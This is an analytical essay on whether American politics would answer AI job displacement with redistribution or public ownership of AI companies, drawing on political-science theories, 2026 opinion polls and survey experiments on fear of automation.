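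A law passed this way is also easier to undo. In 2025 Republicans used reconciliation to cut back clean-energy tax credits that Democrats had passed by the same process in 2022.

Before 2029, Democrats' best chance may be bargaining over bills that Trump needs. Chatham House's *What the US midterms could mean for Trump's power* (2026) points to government funding and the debt ceiling, the legal limit on federal borrowing. Chatham House expects the government to reach the ceiling by mid-2027, after which the Treasury could use accounting measures to delay default for six to nine months. In the pivot model, passing nothing would then mean a shutdown or a default, which the president may find worse than some extra spending on the unemployed. But a default would hurt Democrats' voters too, so a Democratic threat to hold out for an AI tax isn't very believable. Republicans could also raise the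 ceiling before the new Congress sits.

James Curry and Frances Lee give some reason to expect more than stalemate from a polarised Congress. *The Limits of Party* (2020) compares what majority parties in Congress set out to do from the 1980s to the late 2010s with what became law. Majorities failed on about half of their priorities, often because their own members disagreed. When they succeeded, they usually had substantial support from the minority party, and polarisation had not made them much better at passing laws without it.

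This finding suggests that aid is more likely to pass than confiscation. Legislators from both parties can agree to extend unemployment benefits with borrowed money, as senators did when they passed the main pandemic relief bill of March 2020 by 96 votes to none. Very few laws that took a large amount of wealth from an identifiable group have had that kind of support. Legislators who make deals across party lines are also leaving Congress. Roll Call's *How Congress is losing its path(s)* (July 2026) reported that narrow majorities, fewer deal-makers and struggles with the president were closing off Congress's usual routes to passing laws. The election ended the narrow majorities, but among Republicans known for crossing party lines, Collins lost her seat, Thom Tillis retired and Bill Cassidy lost his primary.

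### How attention and prepared plans produce sudden change

Pivot theories start from a given proposal, whereas John Kingdon studied why officials take up some issues and ignore others. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government who worked on health and transport. It describes three streams that run largely separately: problems that officials have come to think they should address, policy proposals that specialists develop and revise for years, and politics, including elections and the national mood. Large change becomes possible when the three come together in what Kingdon called a policy window, which usually closes quickly. Advocates he called policy entrepreneurs spend years waiting for one, with their proposals ready.

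Kingdon's account implies that Congress would respond to an AI jobs shock with a policy that had already been developed. Unemployment insurance has a strong advantage because states already run it and Congress has extended it in many recessions. A national fund holding AI shares would need new staff, rules for voting the shares and an answer to the constitutional objections. Its supporters would have to settle most of that before the crisis. Anthropic's tiered policies tied to unemployment are partly an attempt to have a plan ready when officials start looking for one.

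Job losses from AI may enter the problem stream slowly, because reporters can film a factory closing on a particular day but have little to film when thousands of employers quietly decide not to hire graduates. The politics stream moved faster. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), voters' anger over AI data centres helped Democrats win in 2026. But opposing a data centre is different from demanding a tax to support displaced workers, and the president's veto keeps the policy window mostly shut.

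Kingdon's theory is hard to test because a researcher can nearly always find three converging streams after a law has passed, and the theory does not predict when the next window will open. It is more useful for predicting which proposals would have a chance than for predicting whether any will pass.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered a more testable account, called punctuated equilibrium, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Congress can deal with only a few issues at a time and leaves the rest to small groups of specialists, officials and companies. These groups keep control partly through a favourable public image of what they do. Policy changes little for long periods, even as problems build up. When critics change that image, they can take the issue to courts, states or different congressional committees, and policy changes in a burst.

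Nuclear power was one of their main cases. In the 1950s a small circle of officials and companies promoted it as cheap, modern energy. Critics later recast it as dangerous and found sympathetic audiences outside that circle, and by the end of the 1970s utilities had stopped ordering reactors. AI companies could lose control of their issue in a similar way if debate shifts from national competitiveness to family members losing their jobs. The theory does not predict which policies would follow a burst of change. Nuclear power's critics won tighter regulation and delays, and public anger at AI could produce bans on particular uses or licensing rules that protect professions just as easily as redistribution or nationalisation.

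Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues tested the pattern in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009). They measured how often yearly percentage changes of different sizes occurred in spending on different government functions in several Western democracies. If governments adjusted spending smoothly in response to many small, unrelated pressures, the changes would form a bell curve, and a change more than four standard deviations from the average would occur about once in 16,000 cases. The actual budgets had more tiny changes and more huge ones than a bell curve would, and fewer in between. The pattern held in both presidential and parliamentary systems and was stronger where institutions made decisions harder to reach.

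This is good evidence that spending tends to stand still and then jump, but weaker evidence that limited attention is the reason. Wars and recessions are sudden, so a government that responded to events promptly and in proportion would also make some huge changes. The pivot model predicts jumps too, because drift can continue for a long time before a pivot agrees to change policy. Budget figures also do not include laws that transfer ownership, so they show little about nationalisation.

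### What stays once Congress has acted

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), Paul Pierson argued that early policy choices can become harder to reverse with each year that people adapt to them. For example, many American employers began offering health insurance in the 1940s. Insurers, hospitals and workers built their plans around it, and later reformers faced millions of people afraid of losing their coverage. Pierson also described policy feedback, in which a policy creates supporters or opponents who shape later policy. His earlier book *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) showed how organised beneficiaries helped limit the cuts that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher could make.

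Andrea Campbell found strong evidence of feedback in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003). Social Security gave older Americans money, free time and a shared interest in defending the programme, and their political activity rose as it grew. Poorer pensioners, who usually take less part in politics than richer ones, were especially active when Social Security was at stake.

If Pierson is right, the first response to AI will matter more than its size suggests. A small yearly dividend from a public fund would give every adult a reason to defend the fund, whereas retraining courses would mostly create supporters among the colleges that teach them. But payments do not always win enough support to last. The enlarged child tax credit of 2021 reached most families with children, yet Congress let it lapse after a year because Democrats could not get a fiftieth Senate vote to renew it.

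Jacob Hacker's work on drift explains how opponents of redistribution can win without repealing anything. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), he showed that American social programmes came to cover a shrinking share of the risks people faced, partly because their opponents blocked updates. The federal minimum wage, for example, reached $7.25 an hour in 2009, and Congress left it there for more than fifteen years while inflation cut its value by about a third.

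AI would produce this kind of drift in unemployment insurance and payroll taxes. Unemployment insurance would cover a smaller share of the jobless if more of them were graduates who had never been hired. And if AI shifts income from wages to profits, payroll taxes will raise less, even though no one voted to cut them. The opponents of redistribution in Hacker's account would be comfortable with both changes, at least until the law redistributed less than they preferred.

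Robert Higgs, an economist critical of big government, argued from American history in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows rapidly in wars and depressions, then shrinks afterwards without returning to its earlier path. In his account, emergency agencies find new purposes, courts approve powers that later governments reuse, and people get used to the state doing more. His argument implies that some of the taxes and controls adopted in an AI employment crisis would outlast it.

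The ratchet theory is hard to test because government was also growing for other reasons, which makes it difficult to estimate what spending would have been without the crisis. The theory also fits AI poorly. When a war ends, a government can decide which emergency measures to keep, but permanent job displacement would have no clear end. Emergency taxes could therefore last longer, but legislators could also be more reluctant to introduce them because they could not promise that the cost was temporary.

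### What investors can do without lobbying

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), Charles Lindblom argued that companies' strongest advantage in influencing policy is that elected governments depend on them to invest and hire, which matters more than their campaign funding or lobbying. If a proposed tax makes investment less attractive, companies will invest less in their own interest, without coordinating a threat. Voters then blame the government for lost jobs. Politicians expect this, so they drop the proposal early, often before anyone has lobbied them.

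In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988), Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein found this argument only partly right. Once a well-designed tax is in force, a government can redistribute nearly any share of profits without discouraging investment. But investment may fall before then, while investors expect the tax and the government has not yet introduced it.

For example, suppose an AI company can invest 100 this year and get 110 back next year, a return of 10%. If a 50% profits tax is already in force and lets the company deduct the whole investment at once, the deduction saves 50 in tax, so the investment costs the owners only 50. Next year they pay 55 in tax and keep 55, which is still a 10% return on their 50. If the tax instead begins next year, the owners get no deduction today. They put in the full 100 and keep only 55, so they would do better to take the money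 out of the company now.

This is a serious problem for a party that plans to campaign on AI taxes for two years while Trump vetoes its bills. Investors would have until at least 2029 to prepare for a tax that may never pass. A bill could reduce the damage by letting companies deduct earlier investments, but only if companies believed the deduction would survive the next election. The model also leaves out companies moving abroad. Data centres are hard to move once built, but a company can build its next one in another country.

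The same problem is worse under nationalisation, because owners who expect to lose their company without full compensation have little reason to keep building it. A government can avoid most of this problem by buying a minority stake at the market price, but that requires public money.

Structural power is hard to measure because its clearest effect would be proposals that nobody makes. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), which studied rules on company takeovers in Europe and Japan, suggests that public attention limits this power. Managers usually got their way when voters paid little attention, because politicians relied on their expertise, but they were much less secure once an issue became salient. AI companies already get more public attention than they once did.

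### Whether policy follows opinion

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) is the best-known test of whose preferences prevail in Washington. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about whether people favoured a proposed change in national policy, and checked whether each change happened within four years. For every question, they estimated support among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution, and scored the positions of major interest groups.

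Policy changes with more support from middle-income Americans were more likely to be adopted. But when Gilens and Page also accounted for the preferences of affluent Americans and interest groups, the effect of middle-income support almost disappeared, while those two groups kept substantial effects. The government adopted about 18% of changes that a fifth of affluent people favoured, and about 45% of those that four-fifths favoured. Even when around 80% of all Americans wanted a change, they got it only about 43% of the time, much as the pivot model would predict.

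Replies to the study give good reasons to doubt the claim, made in many newspapers, that it proved America was an oligarchy. Omar Bashir (2015) ran simulations and found that the statistical test could badly underestimate the influence of middle-income people, partly because the two income groups' opinions were so closely correlated that their effects were hard to separate. The study's three measures together also explained only about 7% of the variation in which policies the government adopted.

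Peter Enns (2015) made a different objection. Affluent and middle-income people tended to rank policies in a similar order, even where the affluent supported a policy more strongly. A government that listened only to the affluent would therefore still give middle-income people much of what they wanted. Gilens answered that this was "democracy by coincidence", and that people who get their way only when the affluent agree with them don't have much power.

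J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien examined disagreements between the middle class and the affluent in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017). Majorities of the two groups were on the same side in about 90% of Gilens and Page's questions. In the remaining 185, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. With so few cases, a gap of that size could easily be chance. The poor got their way noticeably less often when neither of the other groups agreed with them.

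If AI alarms professionals too, Gilens and Page's affluent group would side with the middle on unemployment benefits, and the dispute over the study would hardly matter. The two groups might well disagree on a wealth tax. Even then, people at the 90th income percentile are mostly well-paid professionals, so the data show almost nothing about the influence of the few people who own large shares of AI companies. The survey questions also end in 2002 and cover only policy changes that pollsters thought worth asking about.

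Opinion can also change in response to policy. *Degrees of Democracy* (Soroka and Wlezien, 2010) compared public preferences and spending in the United States, Britain and Canada. It found that spending tended to follow public demand, and that demand for more fell once spending rose, much as a thermostat turns off the heating when a room is warm. This can work against the feedback Pierson described, since a new programme may gain defenders while reducing the wider public's appetite for another. Supporters of a public stake in AI companies would then have reason to press for it before Congress raises unemployment benefits, because a moderately successful relief bill could remove much of the fear they rely on.

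## What opinion surveys find

### The 69% for public ownership

In July 2026, news outlets reported that 69% of Americans wanted AI companies to hand half their stock to a public fund. The figure came from the *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) by the survey company Verasight, which questioned 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June. A random half of them, 849 people, read that a senator had recently proposed a law making AI companies give half of their shares to "a fund owned by the American public". They could support or oppose the idea, strongly or somewhat, but there was no "don't know" option. The other half read the same question, except that it named the bill's sponsor, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders.

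Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans were in favour when the question left out his name. When it included his name, support was five points lower overall, at 64%, and eleven points lower among Republicans, at 48%. The overall drop could easily be chance, because each half of the sample has a margin of error of about four points. The drop among Republicans is probably real, but with perhaps 300 of them in each half, it is only just larger than chance would explain.

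The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026) presented the result as a shift in opinion but cited no earlier poll with the same question. Support was highest among young people. When the question did not mention Sanders, 81% of those under 30 were in favour, compared with 62% of those over 64. This fits other signs that young people are impatient with the economic system. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 68% of people under 35 viewed socialism positively or neutrally and 47% viewed capitalism that way, although including neutral answers may overstate the popularity of both.

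Few people strongly supported the stock transfer. Strong support ranged from 16% to 25% across age groups when the question didn't name Sanders, compared with 47% to 63% for making AI companies publish their safety tests.

### How wording moves the answer

Majority support from Republicans for taking half of a company's shares is surprising, and the survey's design probably explains some of it. Sanders had introduced the bill that same month, so most respondents can't have thought much about it, but people often answer survey questions anyway. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked people around Cincinnati about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion.

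When Verasight asked whether the government or AI companies should have the final say on safety, it offered "I'm not sure" as an answer, and 35% chose it. If the same share had chosen it on the stock transfer, and everyone else had split as before, about 45% would have supported the transfer and about 21% would have opposed it, leaving the proposal well ahead but without a majority.

The order of the questions may also have raised support for the stock transfer. In the published questionnaire it comes near the end, after questions about AI-assisted biological weapons, cyberattacks on hospitals, AI that nobody can shut down, the companies' motives and the respondent's own finances. Someone who has just answered those questions is likely to feel more negative about AI companies than someone who hears about the bill on the radio.

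Survey researchers also worry about acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever an interviewer proposes. It seems a smaller problem here, because Verasight's respondents agreed with some statements about AI far more than others, from 41% who thought it was having a positive effect on society to 73% who thought it threatened human connection.

Leaving costs out of a survey question can inflate support for any kind of proposal, and the clearest evidence comes from health care. In January 2019 the research organisation KFF found that 56% of Americans favoured a national health plan covering everyone, but support fell to 37% when interviewers added that most people would pay more in taxes. The Verasight question leaves out that the transfer would dilute the shares in people's pension accounts, and that companies might invest less or move work abroad. It also omits what a citizen would receive,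 and a promised dividend could push support up.

Two weeks earlier, Verasight itself found much lower support for a related idea. It showed 1,000 adults seven policies and invited them to tick any they would ask politicians to adopt. *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports that the most popular, a tax on AI companies and data centres that would pay a dividend to all Americans, got only 39.9%. Free retraining got 37.3% and easier access to unemployment benefits 36.3%, so the tax's lead means little. Just 8.7% wanted politicians to do nothing. A tick list probably understates support, since people skip items they would have backed if asked directly, but backing a proposal when asked is still very different from choosing it from a list.

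### Which remedies hold up against objections

A better test is whether people still support a policy after reading an argument against it. The Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP) and the polling firm Blue Rose Research tested 79 economic policies this way, with 56,000 respondents. People read very short arguments for and against a policy and then had to support or oppose it. Net support is the percentage in favour minus the percentage against, so +40 means 70% were in favour and 30% against.

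In CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), 61 of the 79 policies had more supporters than opponents. Support exceeded opposition by at least 15 points for 48 policies, and by at least 40 points for the top 12. Policies on training and the labour market were much more popular than those on taxation, income support or public ownership. CSAIP notes that the tax and ownership policies were also the least familiar.

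Linking a policy to AI does not seem to make it more popular. Of the 48 policies that mentioned AI directly, 31 had majority support. So did 30 of the 31 general policies that did not mention it directly, if CSAIP counted majorities the same way throughout. Some of that gap must come from the choice of policies, because CSAIP included the general ones as a baseline and many of them are familiar.

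CSAIP is an interested sponsor. *Announcing the Center for Shared AI Prosperity* describes plans to lobby Congress for ways of sharing AI's gains, and names the pollster David Shor among the founders. Blue Rose is Shor's firm, as Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* notes, so the same people have a stake in the cause and in the polling. A one-sentence objection in a poll is also much milder than an advertising campaign. But CSAIP has no obvious reason to understate support for taxes and public ownership, so that part of the result is more believable.

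Other surveys also find that people prefer help connected to work. The progressive pollster Data for Progress asked voters about a tax on AI companies and varied what the money would pay for. Support was 74% each for a training programme for displaced workers and a job-creation programme, 70% for expanded unemployment insurance, and 59% for universal basic income. Commenting on a Milken Institute and Harris poll, Fortune (2026) concluded that workers wanted help through the transition, including wage insurance, more than "a check to sit it out".

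| Survey | Proposal | Choices | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, 18–19 June 2026 | AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund | Support or oppose | 69% |
| The same, naming Sanders | As above | Support or oppose | 64% |
| Verasight, 3–8 June 2026 | AI tax, paid out as a dividend to everyone | Tick any of seven | 40% |
| The same | Free retraining | Tick any of seven | 37% |
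| Data for Progress | AI tax to fund job training | Support for each use of the tax | 74% |
| The same | AI tax to fund universal basic income | Support for each use of the tax | 59% |

Opponents of basic income have found similar support for it. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, and the pollster Rasmussen found that 62% of voters favoured taxing technology companies to pay for one, which an opinion piece in The Western Journal treated as alarming. Sponsor bias is a less likely explanation when opposing sides get nearly the same result. But neither result is strong evidence of support for a particular scheme. Jerusalem Demsas, editor of the magazine The Argument, pointed out that people might be imagining $15,000 a year or $50,000.

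Blue Rose has also asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world in which AI and robots do almost all paid work. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that the most popular arrangement was for every citizen to own an equal share of the machines. Even among Trump voters, broad sharing was more popular than private ownership. But respondents preferred a government job guarantee to a basic income, and few thought a life without work would be good. The public may therefore support giving citizens shares in AI companies more readily than the regular payments those shares would presumably fund. The scenario is remote, though, and people who endorse equal ownership in an imaginary economy may not want the government to take shares from anyone today.

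### Who is afraid, and whether party now divides them

Fear of job loss has grown from an already high level. In the yearly survey that Gallup runs with Bentley University, 79% of Americans said in 2026 that AI would reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows that the rise was largest among adults under 30, from 62% to 75%. The share of all adults who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%, close to the 40% recorded in 2023. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that views of AI leaned negative, even among younger adults, although more people were using chatbots.

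Most of this fear is about the country or the future rather than personal harm people have already suffered. In Verasight's June survey, 47% were very concerned about AI leading to job loss, but only 19% felt a great deal of anxiety about its implications for employment and job security. Most respondents (63%) said AI companies had made no difference to their own finances. A quarter said the companies had made them worse off, a large share given how small the measured losses are, and some of them may be blaming AI for other troubles.

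People also expect the economy to grow. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on an index of opinion about AI that Axios and the polling company CivicScience launched in October, based on more than 7,300 adults. Those expecting faster growth outnumbered those who did not by 10 percentage points, but those who doubted that AI would create more jobs outnumbered those who expected it to by about 30. If the pessimists about jobs are right, the median voter in Meltzer and Richard's model would probably want a higher tax.

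The insurance models gave a reason to watch well-paid professionals in particular, and so far they are more hopeful about AI than low-paid workers. Semafor's *AI exacerbates class divide, progressive poll shows* reported that four in ten workers earning $100,000 or more expected AI to make their jobs better, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000. The poll's sponsor, Groundwork Collaborative, is a liberal group, but the income gap is wide. Professionals who expect AI to help them have little reason yet to join poorer workers in demanding protection. However, Verasight found similar support for the stock transfer across income groups, which suggests that professionals were not defending their shareholdings, although most may not have considered that their own shares were involved.

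Most Americans also say AI is moving too fast or should slow down. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% said so. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% said in February that AI was advancing too quickly, while 16% were not sure. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 30% said companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% said companies should slow down.

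The same poll found that 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 39% in Gallup's poll. A politician could honestly quote either number, because the questions differed. Gallup asked about society in general and let people answer that harm and good were equal, which 52% did.

Support for slowing AI also does not imply support for redistribution, because someone who thinks the government can delay the technology has less need of compensation for its effects. About eight in ten Americans told the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) that protecting workers should be a high priority for the government in dealing with AI, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that majorities of both parties agreed. But "protecting workers" could mean retraining, a ban on certain layoffs or cash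 payments, and the two parties' voters may well mean different things by it.

Party seems to matter more than it did in the spring. In an Economist poll by YouGov (2026) around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's October results, the figures were about three-quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans. Between the two polls, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace and Trump publicly rejected the idea. Republicans may have followed their president, much as some appear to have backed away from the stock transfer when they saw Sanders's name. The pollsters used different samples and questions, so the comparison is suggestive at most. Still, it is a reason not to count on support from 59% of Republicans if the bill became a fight between the parties.

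Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI, however. Few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party was better at handling the issue, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. After the election, Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) found that midterm voters favoured the progressive position on AI by double digits. Navigator is a progressive pollster, and voters who agree with its description of a position may not trust Democrats to carry it out. Republicans still have room to offer their own version.

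### Attitudes in other democracies

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a spring 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share was the same in Italy, but about a third in the median country and only 16% in South Korea. The European Commission's 2024 Eurobarometer survey found that 62% of people in the European Union viewed robots and AI at work positively. Stronger unemployment benefits may explain some of the calm elsewhere, but so could less exposure to AI companies' warnings. Neither survey tested these explanations or asked whether governments should tax or own AI companies.

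In July 2024 YouGov found that about four in five Britons wanted water companies in the public sector, but Labour won a large majority that month without promising to nationalise them. Conditions in Britain favoured nationalisation, because water companies are familiar, widely disliked and unable to leave the country, and Britain has far fewer veto points than the United States. Since lasting support on that scale did not lead a cautious party to adopt the policy, a single American poll about AI stock is weak evidence that a party will act on its result.

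### How little AI weighs when people vote

Attitudes towards AI have affected elections less than their strength would suggest. In March 2026, AI ranked 30th of 40 issues in Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), which asked people to pick the most important from competing issues. However, it was rising faster than any other issue the firm tracked. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, about 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026).

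After the November midterms the figure was lower still. Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said at a Newsweek event that just 1% of respondents named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest of all the options. He added that the same voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers when his firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, as Mills reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). Because the second question took a crackdown for granted, the answers show which industries are unpopular, not how much voters care.

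The 1% figure probably understates AI's influence. A voter who is angry about electricity bills near a data centre, or angry that their daughter can't find a first job, may well tell a pollster that the issue was prices or the economy. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at the same event that voters weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing, but felt that the world was moving faster and further out of their control. National figures can also hide strong local feeling, which showed in the votes on data centres.

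Voters now give AI low priority, but that could change fast. Jain compared AI with abortion. Polls had long shown that most Americans opposed ending the constitutional right to abortion, but they did not show how much ending it would hurt Republicans politically until the Supreme Court did so in 2022. Abortion-rights campaigners already knew what law they wanted, whereas Mamo said Democrats did not yet have a robust set of answers on AI and jobs.

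## Experiments that tell people their jobs are at risk

To test whether a more frightened public would want more redistribution, researchers try to make some people more afraid. They assign people at random to read or watch something about automation, or to see nothing, and then ask everyone the same questions about policy. In a large enough sample the groups start out alike on average, so a gap in their answers is probably an effect of what they saw. Polls can't isolate the effect of fear, because people who fear AI also differ from people who don't in income, education and party, and any of those could explain their views on tax.

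Most of these experiments have changed people's worries or factual beliefs more than their views on taxes and benefits, and often the worries didn't change much either.

### A politician's speech about AI

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Three groups each read a different version of a statement by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to promote AI and protect workers. A fourth group read no statement.

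| Change compared with reading nothing, in percentage points | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses when giving reasons | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition on AI | −3.0 | −3.5 | No clear effect |
| Supports redistribution (United States only) | +1.3, could be chance | +1.9, could be chance | +3.6 |

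Among people given no speech, 64% already wanted politicians to intervene, and the pessimistic speech raised this to about 71%. Redistribution here covered minimum wages, a universal income, lower taxes on labour and higher unemployment benefits. Across the three countries together, all three speeches raised support for it slightly and by similar amounts. Because the cheerful speech raised support about as much as the pessimistic one, fear probably did not cause the increase.

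The American result looks more like an effect of fear, since only the pessimistic speech clearly raised support. But the effects of the pessimistic and optimistic speeches differed by about two points, which could easily be chance, and in Germany the pessimistic speech had almost no effect on support for redistribution. The two speeches differed more clearly in their effect on support for taxing robots.

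These estimates may be too low, because many respondents read the text carelessly. When Battiston and colleagues kept only the 8,846 respondents who made fewer than three mistakes about it, the effects roughly doubled. Doubling the American figure would give about seven points, enough to matter in a close vote. However, when 2,991 of the respondents answered a second survey about two months later, the researchers found no remaining difference between the groups on any policy. Donald Trump had won the presidency and Germany's government had collapsed in the meantime, which may have pushed a short text about AI out of people's minds, whereas a real campaign would repeat its message.

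The petitions help show whether people would act on their survey answers. Nearly 43% of respondents said they would sign one of three petitions about AI on Change.org, but only about 3% did so when given the link. None of the speeches made people clearly more willing to sign.

### Closer deadlines, and software doing the work

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a March 2024 experiment in which Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether warnings about AI job loss have more effect when the danger seems closer. Of the 2,440 American adults who took part, three groups read that experts expected AI to threaten jobs from software engineering to nursing by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A fourth group received no date. Support for retraining and universal basic income hardly changed, whichever date people read. Only the 2060 date significantly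 raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable than the closer ones. If so, the result would be less relevant now, since people who have used the AI systems of late 2026 may find an early date easier to believe.

Massimo Anelli and colleagues (2025) used a more vivid treatment, showing workers a video of a large language model performing the core task they did most often in their own jobs. Battiston and colleagues report that the video affected support for restrictive policies, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for classic redistribution. People who see a machine doing their work apparently think first about stopping it. An automation tax could fund large transfers, but voters who support it to slow automation may not care how the money is spent.

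Using the software oneself seems to have a different effect. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts in July 2023. All of them improved an email, compared two arguments and answered questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. The ChatGPT group were no more afraid for their own jobs, and were 7 to 10 points less likely to see AI as a serious threat or to want the government to limit it. But they supported state-funded training more and placed themselves further to the left. Their support for unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs was also slightly higher, but chance could explain the difference.

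Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who expected to gain from AI still wanted help for those who would lose. If that is right, secure professionals could support help for displaced workers without fearing for their own jobs, a motive that the insurance models leave out. The evidence is thin. The researchers had registered a different prediction before they formed this explanation. They also asked people to place themselves on the left-right scale after the policy questions, so some may have placed themselves further left to match their answers. Support for training also does not imply support for a wealth tax.

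Alarm may even make people less politically active. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) ran an experiment with 1,202 people in Britain and repeated it with 1,200 in the United States, reported in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*. People who read that AI would replace workers reported more erosion of their trust in democracy than people who read that it would create jobs, and were less willing to engage politically with AI's future. Because the experiment compared bad news with good news, the good news may have caused part of the gap. In Battiston's experiment, by contrast, the pessimistic speech did not reduce willingness to sign petitions, but it also promised that a politician would act. Granulo similarly suggests, in LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy*, that it could help to tell people that democratic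 choices can still shape AI's future.

### What earlier experiments on automation found

The newer results mostly match what researchers found before ChatGPT. The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) describes three experiments in which Zhang tested whether learning about automation would change Americans' politics. Some people read about automation in general and others about the risk to their own jobs. The information corrected their beliefs about that risk but did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for technological disruption.

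Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, distinguished between compensating workers and protecting them from the technology. In their experiment in Spain, as Haslberger and colleagues summarise it, information about technological risks raised support for slowing technological change but not for compensation. Anelli's videos later produced much the same pattern. One possible reason is that many workers would rather keep their jobs than be paid for losing them. Another, which the Institute for the Future of Work's *Technological risk and policy preferences* reports as the researchers' own speculation, is that politicians have rarely presented redistribution as an answer to automation.

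The main exception comes from the economists Golin and Rauh, who told workers the probability of job loss in their occupation. This changed the levels of taxation and handouts that workers preferred. It also made them say they were more likely to join a union, but no more likely to retrain or change occupation. Most of the effect came from workers who learned that their risk was higher than they had thought, as the insurance models would predict. Zhang also gave some people information about their own jobs and found no effect on policy views, so personal information doesn't reliably change minds. But it seems more likely to do so than general warnings, which people can easily assume apply only to others.

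An average effect near zero can also hide opposite reactions in different groups. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) reversed the usual design by giving Americans and Germans reassuring scientific findings about automation and jobs. Concern fell, but demand for policies rose in some groups and fell in others, depending on what people had believed beforehand. In the British ChatGPT experiment, men's support for unemployment benefits rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale and women's fell by about the same amount. Shifts that cancel out like this don't help a politician build a majority.

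### Why concern rarely becomes support for redistribution

The same gap between concern and policy views appears with income inequality. For *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), Ilyana Kuziemko, Michael Norton, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva gave Americans online information about inequality, including where their own household stood in the income distribution. People became much more likely to call inequality a serious problem, but their support for higher taxes on the rich and for transfers to the poor changed only slightly.

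Distrust of government was part of the researchers' explanation. People can believe that inequality is a serious problem and also that the government would waste the money it raised. To test this, the researchers prompted some respondents to think about things they disliked in government, and support for anti-poverty programmes fell. This is good evidence that distrust can reduce support for redistribution, but weaker evidence that it explains most of the gap, since the experiment did not show what would happen if trust rose.

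Distrust of government could explain why people in the AI experiments favour rules and limits, which don't require them to trust the government with more money. It is a weaker explanation for why almost two-thirds of Battiston's respondents wanted politicians to intervene, and why the pessimistic speech raised that share, because people who thought the government was useless would be unlikely to ask for more intervention. Respondents may trust the government to restrain a company but not to spend that company's profits well. If so, a fund that pays citizens directly should win more support than a tax that goes into the general budget. The experiments described here did not test that comparison.

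Kuziemko and colleagues also found that people often fail to connect a problem with the policy meant to address it. Their one large effect on policy views came from giving people information about the policy itself. Support for raising the federal estate tax doubled when people learned how few estates paid it. A campaign for a wealth tax might therefore gain more support by explaining that nearly everyone would be exempt than by describing what AI will do to jobs.

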